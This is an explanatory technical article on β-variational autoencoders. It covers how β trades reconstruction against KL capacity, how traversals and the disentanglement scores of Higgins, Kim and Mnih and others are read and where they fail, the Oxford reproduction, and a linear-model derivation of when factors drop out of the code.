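# What β-VAEs Learn and Miss in Images, and How Capacity Annealing Changes It

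## How a β-VAE encodes an image

A β-VAE (beta variational autoencoder) is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. It trains on images without labels, yet individual numbers often come to represent single visual properties, such as a shape's horizontal position or its size. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the model in *β-VAE* (2017). It adds one adjustable parameter, β, to the variational autoencoder (VAE) from Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013).

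A generative factor is a property that varies across the images of a data set, such as position, size or hair colour. The list of numbers that represents an image is its code, and each number is a latent dimension. A code is disentangled when each latent dimension responds to one generative factor and hardly to the others; otherwise it is entangled. Researchers like disentangled codes because a person can read them, and because knowledge about one factor may carry over to new combinations of the others. However, some factors never get a dimension. Which factors are left out depends largely on how much information the code can carry, which β controls.

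### From pixels to code and back

dSprites is a standard set of computer-drawn shapes, such as a white heart on a black grid of 64 by 64 pixels. The encoder that Higgins and colleagues used for these drawings passes the 4,096 pixels through two layers of 1,200 units, then outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each of ten latent dimensions. Each mean and variance define a Gaussian, or bell curve, over the values that the dimension might take for this heart. This distribution is usually called the posterior.

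The model then draws one value z from each of the ten Gaussians, using the formula

z = μ + σε

where ε is a random number from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If μ is 1.5 and σ is 0.2, a draw of ε = −0.5 gives z = 1.4. When the same heart comes round again, ε might be 0.8 and z would be 1.66. Kingma and Welling wrote the sample this way to keep the randomness in ε, outside the network, so that ordinary gradient-based training can still adjust μ and σ.

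The decoder passes the ten sampled values through three layers of 1,200 units to produce 4,096 outputs, each the probability that one pixel is white. To score the rebuilt heart, the model takes the logarithm of the probability it gave to each pixel's true value and adds these up over all the pixels. For a pixel that is white in the original, a probability of 0.99 adds about −0.01 to the score, and a probability of 0.5 adds about −0.69. For colour photographs, Higgins and colleagues used convolutional layers, 32 latent dimensions and a Gaussian for each pixel value, but the sequence of steps is the same.

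### The training objective

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together so as to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over the images:

L = E[ln p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the image, z is the code, and q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for that image. The decoder assigns the image probability p(x|z) given a code, and E denotes the average over codes sampled from q(z|x). The prior, p(z), is a fixed Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The first part of L is the reconstruction term. The KL term is the divergence averaged over the images, and β is the weight the experimenter gives it.

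With β = 1, L is the objective of the ordinary VAE, which is a lower bound on the log-probability of the image under the model. Higgins and colleagues derived the general form from the problem of making the reconstruction as good as possible while keeping the divergence below a fixed limit. The standard method for such problems replaces the limit with a penalty on the divergence, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, which here is β. The value of β means little outside a given set-up, because the reconstruction term is a sum over pixels and its scale depends on the image size and on how the decoder scores a pixel. Higgins and colleagues used β = 4 for the drawn shapes and β = 250 for photographs of faces.

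For Gaussians the divergence has a closed form. Kingma and Welling gave it, and Muñoz and Ramele (2026), in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*, derive it line by line. For one latent dimension and one image it is

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The divergence is measured in nats, the unit of information based on the natural logarithm; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. A dimension with mean 0 and variance 1 gives ½ (0 + 1 − 0 − 1) = 0. No other mean and variance give zero, because the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The dimension from the heart example, with μ = 1.5 and σ² = 0.04, gives ½ (2.25 + 0.04 + 3.22 − 1), or about 2.25 nats. The noise is independent across dimensions, so the divergence for the whole code is the sum over dimensions.

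### Latent dimensions as noisy channels

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each latent dimension as a noisy channel. The encoder sends μ, the sampling step adds noise with standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives the sum. If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every image, the decoder receives only noise and the channel carries no information about the image. To send information, the encoder must vary μ between images or reduce σ below 1, and either change raises the KL divergence.

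A simple case shows how width relates to information. If σ is the same for every image, and the means are spread so that the samples pooled over the whole data set have mean 0 and variance 1, like the prior, then the average divergence is −ln σ, which grows as σ shrinks.

| Posterior width σ | Average KL (nats) | Same information as a choice among | Penalty at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 value | 0 |
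| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 equally likely values | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 5 equally likely values | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 equally likely values | 9.2 |
| 0.03125 (1/32) | 3.47 | 32 equally likely values | 13.9 |

The third column is exact if the pooled samples also follow the prior's bell shape. In general, the KL term is only an upper bound on the information the code carries about the image, so a KL term of 10 nats means the code carries at most 10 nats. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017) proves this bound and shows that the gap comes from any mismatch between the prior and the pooled distribution of codes.

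Wide posteriors lose information because they overlap. With σ = 0.5, a heart whose mean is 0.1 and a neighbouring heart whose mean is 0.4 produce almost the same samples, so no decoder can reliably recover the original heart from a sample. If a pixel is white in one heart and black in the other, the decoder's best output is a probability near 0.5, which looks grey. These grey pixels cause the blur typical of β-VAE reconstructions. Each adds about 0.69 nats to the reconstruction loss, while a pixel predicted correctly with certainty adds none.

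Raising β makes the model drop detail that affects only a few pixels. For example, narrowing a latent's σ from 0.5 to 0.2 adds 0.92 nats to the KL term. At β = 1, this change improves the objective if it makes the decoder certain of at least two pixels it had given even odds. At β = 4, the penalty is 3.7 nats, and the change must do so for six. Higgins and colleagues found in their trained models that higher β often improved disentanglement but could blur images and lose factors that make only minor changes in pixel space. In a linear model, the threshold at which a factor drops out has an exact formula. To soften the trade-off, Burgess and colleagues proposed capacity annealing, which holds the KL term to a target that rises gradually during training.

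The information tends to fall as β rises, but measurements do not always follow this trend. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, trained β-VAEs at values of β from 1 to 16 and found that their estimate of the information rose at β = 2.

Overlap also affects how the code is arranged. Confusing two images adds little reconstruction error if they look alike, so the loss is lowest when similar images sit next to each other. A small step along a dimension then makes a small change in the picture. It is harder to explain why the dimensions should line up with factors like size or horizontal position, but Burgess and colleagues offer a hypothesis. Some factors improve reconstruction more than others, so they are worth encoding more precisely. The encoder can set a separate noise width for each dimension, but it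 cannot tilt the noise across dimensions. It therefore needs two different dimensions to give one factor a narrow width and another a wide one.

### Reading the KL of a dimension, and a traversal

A latent dimension's KL divergence, averaged over a data set, shows whether the model uses that dimension. The average is clearly above zero for an active dimension and near zero for an inactive one, which the decoder ignores. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) formally defined this pattern as the polarised regime. In inactive dimensions, which the paper calls "passive", the mean stays close to 0 and the variance close to 1 for every image, while in active ones the variance is far below 1. A model with ten latent dimensions may end up with five or six active ones.

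Not every dimension is clearly active or inactive. Clapham and colleagues also describe mixed dimensions, which are active for some images and inactive for others. This may happen when a dimension encodes something that only part of the data set contains. When regularisation is strong, as it is with a high β, some dimensions fit none of these three types. Inactive dimensions can also hold a little information. When Clapham and colleagues rescaled them and gave them to a simple classifier along with the active ones, accuracy rose slightly but consistently. Researchers separate active from inactive dimensions by choosing a threshold on a continuous quantity.

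The KL value of a latent dimension measures how much information the dimension carries, but not what that information represents. To find out what it represents, researchers make a traversal. They encode one image, vary a single latent dimension in steps from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and display the decoded images in a row. This range contains 99.7% of the prior, a standard Gaussian. If a heart in the image only moves upwards along the row, the dimension represents vertical position, at least for images close to that one. If the heart also grows, the dimension entangles position with size.

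Papers usually stack the rows in order of KL, highest first. Burgess and colleagues did this for a model trained with capacity annealing on a coloured version of the shapes. The top row changes vertical position, the rows below it change horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, and the next three change colour. The last two dimensions have a KL of almost zero, and the picture stays the same along their rows.

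Traversals have two weaknesses as evidence. Each row starts from one chosen image, so a dimension that changes only the size of a heart might affect a square differently. Traversals also test only the decoder. To test the encoder, Higgins and colleagues plotted the mean μ of each dimension against the shape's true position, size and rotation, which requires knowing those values.

### The two data sets used most

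dSprites supplies those true values. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, built it as a "unit test" for disentanglement. A program drew every combination of three shapes (square, ellipse, heart), 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions, each combination once and without noise, which comes to 737,280 images. The documentation lists colour as a sixth factor, but the colour is always white, so five factors vary. The counts also give a feel for nats. A choice among 32 positions takes ln 32, or 3.5 nats, a choice among three shapes takes 1.1, and about 13.5 nats are enough to single out any image in the set.

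CelebA is a collection of photographs and has no such ground truth. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, released 202,599 pictures of 10,177 celebrities, with widely varying poses and cluttered backgrounds. Each picture has 40 yes/no labels. TensorFlow's catalogue entry for the data set lists all the labels, including Eyeglasses, Smiling and Sideburns, and gives the image size as 218 by 178 pixels. Higgins and colleagues trained on images of 64 by 64 pixels. The labels only partly stand in for generative factors, because none of them records the angle of the head or the direction of the light, both of which change many pixels.

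The labels are also noisy. Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two people independently label the same 1,000 pictures for *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022). They disagreed about eyeglasses in 3 pictures and about sideburns in 105. Sideburns are also rare, with 718 pictures labeled as having them in a sample of 10,136 that Wu and colleagues examined for another test. A classifier that always answered "no" would be right 93% of the time, so high accuracy on this label proves little by itself.

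### Two ways for a factor to go unlearned

When no row of a traversal shows a factor, the factor may be absent from the code, in which case no method could recover it. It may instead lack its own dimension, in which case it can still be partly recovered, but only from dimensions that represent other things.

To tell whether a factor is absent from the code or only lacks its own dimension, researchers train a separate predictor to infer the factor from the whole code. Eastwood and Williams, whose framework *DCI-ES* (2022) extends, define three measures. Informativeness is how well the whole code predicts a factor, and completeness is high when a single dimension is enough to predict it. An absent factor therefore has no informativeness, while a factor without its own dimension has some informativeness but low completeness. Disentanglement is high when each dimension helps to predict only one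 factor.

A high disentanglement score is not evidence that the code captures every factor. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Who Guards the Guardians?* with codes they built by hand. When they deleted nine out of ten factors, the standard disentanglement score stayed perfect, because it depends only on how cleanly the remaining numbers match the remaining factors.

The β = 4 model trained by Higgins and colleagues recovered shape in dSprites only partially. They found dimensions for position, size and rotation but reported none for shape. Yet a linear classifier using the whole code identified the shape correctly 50% of the time. Guessing among the three shapes would give 33%, but the fairer baseline is the 39% achieved with the code of an untrained network, so the trained model's code contained some information about shape. Because a linear classifier can miss information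 that a more flexible one would find, its success is stronger evidence that the code contains this information than its failure would have been that the code lacks it.

Alphonse and Scaife (2026), in *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy*, found the same pattern with real images. They trained a β-VAE with β = 2.3 on pictures of radio galaxies, which astronomers sort into two classes according to whether the brightest regions lie near the centre or towards the outer edges. The transition between classes was gradual across the latent space, and no single dimension represented the class.

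With faces, correlations between labels are a further complication. Sideburns occur almost only on men, so a classifier can guess the Sideburns label better than chance from a code that records gender but nothing about sideburns. A fairer test is to check whether the codes for men with sideburns differ from those for otherwise similar men without them.

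## Simple shapes trained at a fixed β

Higgins and colleagues kept β at 4 throughout training on dSprites, and five of the ten latent dimensions became active. Dimension z6 followed the shape's horizontal position, z2 its vertical position and z1 its size, while z5 and z7 both followed its rotation. The other five settled at the prior, as *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2016) reported for the first version of the experiment.

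The plots of the encoder's means show each dimension's μ averaged over all images that share a position, as a map of 32 by 32 values. Curves show the same averages for each size and each rotation. A dimension that encodes only horizontal position has a map that changes from left to right, and flat curves for size and rotation. With β = 1, the same network learned one dimension that encoded only rotation, and each of the others mixed at least two factors.

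A second test measured how precise the β = 4 code was. A linear classifier given the whole code correctly identified which of 32 horizontal positions the shape was in for 52% of images, and which of 40 rotations it had for 20%. Principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image by the directions in pixel space along which the data vary most, did better on horizontal position, at 61%. The β-VAE's clearest advantage was in rotation, where PCA reached only 6%, no better than an untrained network.

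In the 2016 paper, shape got no dimension of its own, and discrete factors like it were left to future work. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (Shi, 2026) found that shape and size tend to share one dimension, whose values form a separate cluster for each of the 18 combinations of shape and size. The effect was strongest in models with an added entropy term, but a plain β-VAE with β = 4 showed a similar pattern.

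The result also depends on how finely the data set samples its factors. Higgins and colleagues chose the factor values so that neighbouring images differ in as few pixels as possible. When they used fewer, more widely spaced values, disentanglement fell. The model still succeeded on a subset about 55% of the original size that kept the fine spacing, so the smaller number of images alone does not explain the drop.

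### Why rotation takes two dimensions

Horizontal position fits along a line because it has two ends. Rotation is circular, so a heart turned by 359 degrees looks almost the same as one turned by 1 degree. A single latent dimension has to cut this circle somewhere, which puts nearly identical images at opposite ends of the line. *Diffusion Variational Autoencoders* (2019) describes this problem for photographs of an object on a turntable.

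Encoding rotation in two dimensions avoids the cut. In the model of Higgins and colleagues, z5 and z7 behaved like the cosine and sine of the angle. An angle of 10 degrees then has the code (0.98, 0.17) and an angle of 350 degrees has the code (0.98, −0.17), so the two similar pictures have codes that are close together. Neither number identifies the angle on its own. The cosine, for example, is the same for both of these angles. Each dimension still responds to only one factor, so the code counts as disentangled, but rotation has low completeness.

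The two dimensions follow the shape's appearance, not exactly its angle. An ellipse looks the same after half a turn and a square after a quarter turn, so as the shape makes one full turn, z5 and z7 go through one cycle for the heart, two for the ellipse and four for the square. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) shows the same pattern in other trained models, with two peaks for the ellipse and four for the square. A given pair of values therefore stands for different angles depending on the shape.

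The circular arrangement also leaves a hole in the middle of the plane, where the Gaussian prior is densest. In *Explorations in Homeomorphic Variational Auto-Encoding*, Falorsi, de Haan and colleagues (2018) point out that a continuous encoder cannot avoid such holes if it keeps different images apart. The mismatch with the prior adds to the KL term without adding information about the image.

Colour hue is also circular and behaves the same way. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, trained β-VAEs on 100,000 images in which only an object's hue and size varied. The model split hue between two dimensions, which removed 67% and 58% of the uncertainty about it. Their measure of completeness stayed near 0.62 for every β from 0.3 to 15, so tuning β did not help. Changing the latent space helped in an experiment with rotated handwritten digits. *Constructing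 VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology* (2026) compares two models, each with three latent coordinates. The ordinary Gaussian model spread rotation over all three, while a model with one circular coordinate kept rotation in that coordinate.

A β-VAE does not always find the cosine and sine arrangement. Gupta and colleagues also retrained the model on dSprites, and at their chosen β of 10 it recovered rotation less well than any other factor. When they varied only size and rotation, the only active dimension encoded size. That test used just 240 images, and they rely on it only for the general pattern.

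### Scoring disentanglement with a classifier

Looking at plots does not give a number for comparing models, so Higgins and colleagues devised a score. It measures how easily a simple classifier can tell, from the codes alone, which factor a set of image pairs has in common:

1. Choose one factor at random, for example size.
2. Draw two images that have the same size but random values for the other factors.
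3. Encode both images and take the absolute difference between their means μ in each dimension.
4. Repeat this for many pairs and average the differences. The result is one list of ten numbers, with the label "size".
5. Produce many such lists, with different factors held constant, and train a linear classifier to predict the label from the list. The score is its accuracy on new lists.

Higgins and colleagues tested the classifier on 5,000 lists. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses 64 pairs for each list and 10,000 lists for training.

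Suppose one dimension encodes only size. When both images in every pair have the same size, the average difference in that dimension is close to zero. In a dimension whose values are spread evenly with variance 1, two random images differ by about 1.15 on average. An average over 64 pairs typically lies within 0.1 of that, so the near-zero average is easy to detect. Higgins and colleagues chose a linear classifier because they wanted one too simple to do the disentangling itself.

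They scored four factors: the two positions, size and rotation. Random guessing would therefore give 25%.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| True factor values | 100% |
| DC-IGN | 99.3% |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.23% |
| PCA, ten components | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| VAE, β = 1 | 61.58% |
| Raw pixels | 45.75% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14% |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | 42.03% |

DC-IGN is a partially supervised autoencoder in which the experimenter assigns latent dimensions to factors in advance. The β-VAE matched it without that supervision. InfoGAN trains one network to generate images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, and also trains the first to make some of its input numbers recoverable from the image.

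PCA's score of 84.9% is surprisingly high, well above the ordinary VAE's. Higgins and colleagues note that PCA components do not generally line up with the generative factors, so a method can evidently score well without giving each factor its own dimension.

### The inverted U

Higgins and colleagues repeated the experiment with different values of β and different numbers of latent dimensions. For a given number of dimensions, the score rose with β and then fell. They attribute the lower scores at both ends to the capacity of the code. At low β, the code can carry more information than the factors need, so there is little pressure on the model to arrange it efficiently. When β is very high, the capacity is too small for all the factors, and the model blends several of them into a few dimensions.

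Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, explain the peak by splitting the KL term into two parts:

KL term = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

I(x; z) is the information the code carries about the image, and q(z) is the distribution of codes pooled over the data set. Penalising the first part removes information from the code. Penalising the second part pushes q(z) towards the prior, in which the dimensions are independent, and this encourages disentanglement. β multiplies both parts, so raising it helps only until the loss of information outweighs the gain in independence.

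Disentanglement scores can fall abruptly as β rises. In the hue and size experiment of Gupta and colleagues, a score for how far each dimension specialises in one factor was 0.98 at β = 15 and 0.29 at β = 20. In *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) argue that such falls occur because the code loses almost all its information about the factors, which pushes scores that depend on this information towards zero. When they added a second penalty on reconstruction error, the scores stayed high over a wider range of β.

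Even one data set may have no single best β. *Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* (2025) reports that each factor reached its highest disentanglement score at a different β on Cars3D, a set of computer-drawn cars.

### Normalised β

Models with more latent dimensions needed a higher β to reach their peak. To put different models on a common scale, Higgins and colleagues rewrote the objective in terms of averages. They divided it by the number of input values, N, which turns the reconstruction term into an average per value. They then expressed the KL term as the number of latent dimensions, M, times the average per dimension. The weight between the two averages is the normalised β:

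β_norm = β × M / N

For the shapes, the normalised β is 4 × 10 / 4,096, or about 0.01. The model for the CelebA photographs has 32 latent dimensions and 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 input values, so its normalised β is 250 × 32 / 12,288, or about 0.65.

If the shapes were drawn on a grid of 128 by 128 pixels, β would have to rise from 4 to 16 to keep the same normalised value. But normalising does not explain why β differs so much between the shapes and the faces. Both models have roughly 400 input values per latent dimension, so β differs by a factor of 63 before normalising and 67 after.

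The decoder also differs, using a Gaussian only for the photographs. With a Gaussian, the reconstruction error is the squared difference divided by twice the assumed variance of the pixel noise. A model with β = 250 and a noise variance of 0.01 therefore gives reconstruction error the same relative weight as one with β = 2.5 and a variance of 1. Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021) conclude in *β-VAE Reproducibility* that a β-VAE with such a decoder is equivalent to an ordinary VAE with a different noise variance.

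### The Oxford reproduction

Fil and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, set out to repeat the shapes experiment and pointed out two details in the appendix of the original paper. First, the score left out shape. Second, Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each model from different random seeds, scored each copy three times, and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to remove runs in which training had diverged. The published margin of ±0.1 points for the β-VAE therefore describes only the upper half of its scores.

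The Oxford team kept all their runs and computed the score both with and without shape. The table compares their medians over four seeds with the original figures.

| Method | Original, four factors | Reproduction, four factors | Reproduction, five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | not tested | 81.8% | 64.8% |
| β = 1 | 61.6% | 81.4% | 63.8% |
| β = 4 | 99.2% | 95.2% | 76.6% |
| β = 10 | not tested | 88.8% | 79.7% |
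| PCA | 84.9% | 89.9% | 71.5% |
| ICA | 42.0% | 84.1% | 69.4% |

β = 4 still beat β = 1, but by 14 points where the original gap was 38. Most of the change comes from the ordinary VAE, which did far better than in the original. The runs also varied widely. With four factors, the β = 4 models had a mean of 89.1% and a standard deviation of 15.8 points, and PCA had almost the same mean, 89.0%. Four seeds are too few to rank methods this close together, a question that later comparisons of thousands of models take up.

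A convolutional network did better than the original fully connected one. Its median score at the best settings was often close to 100% with four factors and around 90% with five. But when Fil and colleagues looked at traversals from high-scoring models, they generally found that only two of the five factors were well learned, and even those could be entangled.

The score also depends on how many pairs go into each average. When the team raised the number from 16 to 256, the scores of PCA and ICA rose most and the β-VAEs became harder to tell apart. Averaging over more pairs reduces the noise, so the classifier can use small differences that are weak evidence of whether a factor has its own dimension.

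On MPI3D-toy, a set of rendered pictures of a robot arm with seven factors, the best of the four β values was 0.1, followed by 1, though scores were low overall, averaging about 33% across the four values. Matching the normalised β used for the shapes would require a much larger value, β = 12, because these colour images have 12,288 input values and the model has ten latent dimensions. Fil and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction loss is larger relative to the KL term on this harder data set, and that a model must reconstruct images well before it can disentangle them.

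*L-VAE* (Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural, 2025) gives the finding some support. In its experiments, lower values of β, including values below 1, tended to do better on a version of MPI3D and on Isaac3D, another set of rendered scenes. On dSprites, raising β from 1 to 2 improved the score, though the result depended heavily on the learning rate and batch size.

### A perfect score with a factor missing

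The score has a flaw that Kim and Mnih identified: it can reach 100% when one factor is absent from the code. Take a code with clean dimensions for the two positions and size, and nothing for rotation. The average differences look like this:

| Factor held constant | Horizontal dimension | Vertical dimension | Size dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Vertical position | 1.15 | 0 | 1.15 |
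| Size | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Rotation | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

The classifier can recognise rotation by elimination, as the case in which no entry is near zero. A linear rule can do this by giving each encoded factor a score equal to minus the difference in its own dimension, giving rotation a fixed score of −0.5, and picking the highest. When size is held constant, it scores 0 and is picked. When rotation is held constant, the other three factors score −1.15, so rotation is picked. Kim and Mnih show this happening with a trained β-VAE that used three dimensions, for the two positions and size, and ignored rotation, yet scored 100%.

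The 99.23% in the original experiment therefore doesn't show that the model had learned rotation. The evidence for that comes from the plots of z5 and z7 and from the classifier that correctly predicted the exact angle in 20% of images.

The classifier can identify a missing factor by elimination only when no other factor is missing. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, note that if several are missing, the score cannot distinguish between them. With two of five factors missing, the classifier can get the other three right but has to guess between the missing two, so it scores at most 3/5 + ½ × 2/5, or 80%. This may explain the Oxford medians at β = 4. A model that missed both rotation and shape could score close to 100% on four factors, where only rotation counts as missing, but no more than 80% on five. The medians were 95.2% and 76.6%, which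 fits this explanation, but unstable training could also have lowered the scores.

The score can also be high when the code is entangled. Sepliarskaia and colleagues constructed a three-dimensional code for three factors, in which each dimension copies one of two factors at random. The code scored 99.67% even though every factor affects two dimensions. Holding a factor constant reduces the differences in the two dimensions it affects, and a linear classifier can learn to identify the factor from that pair. The classifier's ability to combine dimensions may also explain PCA's high scores.

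Kim and Mnih proposed a replacement score that keeps the classifier from identifying a missing factor by elimination. They hold one factor constant over a batch of images, divide each dimension by its standard deviation over the data set, and find the dimension that varies least. The classifier is given only the index of that dimension and predicts the factor that most often goes with it. A missing factor has no dimension that reliably varies least, so the classifier cannot identify it consistently. β-VAEs with β = 4 averaged about 73% on this score over ten seeds. Even the best of them, at 81%, captured the positions and size but did poorly on rotation and shape.

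The two scores can differ widely for the same model. Shi trained a β-VAE with β = 4 from ten seeds, kept the model with the lowest reconstruction error, and scored it on all five factors. It got 51% on Higgins and colleagues' score and 85% on Kim and Mnih's. Shi leaves open whether the disagreement comes from the code or from the scores, and suggests settling it with a third measure, such as Eastwood and Williams's informativeness and disentanglement.

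## When a factor is worth encoding: a linear model solved by hand

If the decoder is linear and each pixel has Gaussian noise, an exact formula gives the point at which a β-VAE drops a factor. The networks in the experiments are not linear, but the simple case shows that whether a factor is dropped depends on β, the assumed pixel noise, and how much the factor changes the picture.

### The threshold for one factor

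Suppose that only one factor varies across a data set, and that each image is the same average picture plus s times a fixed pattern of pixels, where s is the factor's value, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum of the pattern's squared pixel values is λ, the total pixel variance the factor contributes. A factor that changes 400 pixels by a standard deviation of 1 each has λ = 400, and one that changes five pixels by the same amount has λ = 5. Halving a pattern's contrast divides its λ by four.

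The code has one latent dimension, z. In this section σ² stands for the variance of the pixel noise that the decoder assumes, and v for the posterior variance that the encoder outputs. Training minimises the cost −L, and the best v follows in five steps:

1. Fix the scale of z. The encoder can stretch z and the decoder can shrink it back without changing the picture, so only the KL term depends on the scale. That term is smallest when the codes pooled over the data set have variance 1, like the prior. The noise then supplies v of this variance and the means supply 1 − v.
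2. Put these values into the formula for the KL divergence. The average is ½ (1 − v + v − ln v − 1), or −½ ln v.
3. Find the reconstruction error. A fraction v of the variance in z is noise, so the best linear decoder leaves a fraction v of the factor's pixel variance unexplained. The squared error is λv, and a Gaussian decoder divides it by 2σ².
4. Add the two parts, leaving out constants: cost = λv / 2σ² − (β/2) ln v.
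5. Set the slope with respect to v to zero. This gives λ / 2σ² = β / 2v, so v = βσ²/λ.

Substituting this v into the result of step 2 shows that the dimension carries ½ ln(λ/βσ²) nats.

The variance v cannot exceed 1, because the means cannot have negative variance. If λ is at or below βσ², the loss keeps falling until v reaches 1. The posterior then equals the prior, the KL divergence is zero, and the dimension is inactive. The model does not encode the factor, even though a decoder could have reproduced it.

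With σ² = 1 and β = 4, for example, a factor with λ = 50 has a posterior variance of 0.08 and carries 1.26 nats. Raising β to 50 removes the factor from the code.

In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) solved the general problem with many pixels and many dimensions at β = 1 and found the same posterior variance, σ²/λ. Their solution extends to other values of β because dividing the loss by β replaces σ² with βσ² without changing which solution is best.

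### Several factors and reverse water-filling

If several factors have patterns that are orthogonal in pixel space, their contributions to the loss add up, so the calculation holds for each factor separately. The model reconstructs every factor it keeps with the same squared error, λv = βσ², however large the factor's λ. For a factor it drops, the squared error is the full variance λ.

Rate-distortion theory, which deals with the least information needed to describe data at a given error, gives the same solution for independent Gaussian sources. This solution is called reverse water-filling. Each source whose variance is above a threshold, the water level, receives ½ ln(variance/level) nats, and the other sources receive nothing. The water level is also the error that remains in each encoded source. In the linear β-VAE, it equals βσ².

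Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, confirmed the connection for a linear VAE with one factor. With unlimited training data, its trade-off between information and error exactly matches that of a Gaussian source. With less data, the model does worse than this, especially when the code carries a lot of information. They used the replica method from statistical physics, a strong heuristic but not a rigorous proof, and their simulations agreed closely.

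### Five factors competing for information

The table shows how many nats each of five factors carries as βσ² falls. The factors have orthogonal patterns and pixel variances of 400, 400, 50, 5 and 0.5. When σ² = 1, the first column is β.

| βσ² | λ = 400 (each of two) | λ = 50 | λ = 5 | λ = 0.5 | Total nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
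| 5 | 2.19 | 1.15 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.96 | 0.80 | 0 | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.34 | 2.30 | 1.15 | 0 | 10.1 |
| 0.05 | 4.49 | 3.45 | 2.30 | 1.15 | 15.9 |

The third factor appears once the total passes about 2.1 nats, the fourth at 5.5 and the fifth at 10.1. Setting βσ² equal to the next factor's λ gives each threshold. At the third factor's threshold, the two large factors carry ½ ln(400/50) nats each, which adds up to ln 8, or 2.08.

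Active factors share any further information equally. Between 2.1 and 5.5 nats, three factors are active, so each receives a third of every additional nat. The two large factors therefore keep gaining precision while smaller ones are still unencoded. By the time the fifth factor is worth encoding, the code already distinguishes the equivalent of 28 equally likely values of each large factor.

In this model, capacity annealing lowers the water level, so factors should be encoded in decreasing order of λ. On dSprites, position is encoded first, as expected.

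The calculation doesn't depend on what a factor means to a person. If a user cares about the factor with λ = 0.5, and one of the factors with λ = 400 is the brightness of the background, the model still encodes the background first. Sideburns are at a disadvantage both because they cover a small part of the face and because few people have them.

A factor with a low λ can still be encoded if βσ² is lower. At β = 1 and σ² = 1, an ordinary VAE drops the fifth factor because its pixel variance of 0.5 is less than βσ². The model would encode that factor if the assumed noise variance σ² were below 0.5.

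### Why a latent dimension follows one factor

The calculation so far assumed that each factor has its own dimension. A code could instead mix two factors by rotating them, so that one dimension encodes their sum and another their difference. The decoder could undo the rotation and produce the same images, so it is not obvious why training should favour the unmixed code.

The reason is the noise. With βσ² = 4, the factors with λ = 400 and λ = 50 have posterior variances of 0.01 and 0.08 in the unmixed code, so the encoder sends the large factor more precisely. After a 45-degree rotation, both dimensions affect the picture equally, so the encoder can no longer give more precision to the factor that matters most. The best it can do is give both dimensions a variance of 0.018.

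For a 45-degree mix of two active factors, the extra cost is

β × ln [ ½ (λ₁ + λ₂) / √(λ₁λ₂) ]

The fraction is the arithmetic mean of the two pixel variances divided by their geometric mean. For variances of 400 and 50 it is 225/141, so the mixed code's loss is 0.46β higher, or 1.9 nats at β = 4. For the linear case, this confirms Burgess and colleagues' hypothesis that the model separates factors because their optimal noise widths differ.

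In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius make the argument for decoders in general. They start from the posterior's diagonal covariance matrix, which prevents the encoder from correlating the noise of different dimensions. In their example, a decoder turns two latent dimensions into three pixels, and one dimension affects the pixels much more strongly than the other. When they hold the information in the code constant and choose the best noise widths, rotating the latent space by 45 degrees raises the error due to noise from 24.5 to 52.4 units.

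The best rotation makes different dimensions change the image in orthogonal directions in pixel space. In a linear model, these are the PCA directions. For a nonlinear decoder, the theorem establishes orthogonality for small steps around each image. The proof assumes that every dimension is clearly active or inactive, and it holds the reconstruction from the means fixed while varying the noise and the rotation.

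The "accident" in the title is that designers probably chose the diagonal posterior because it is easy to compute. To test whether the diagonal posterior was responsible, Rolínek and colleagues trained a version whose encoder outputs a full covariance matrix. Their score compares how well the best and second-best dimensions predict each factor, and is highest when only one dimension predicts it.

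| Model | Score, two-factor linear data | Score, dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal posterior | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| β-VAE, full covariance | 0.71 | 0.12 |
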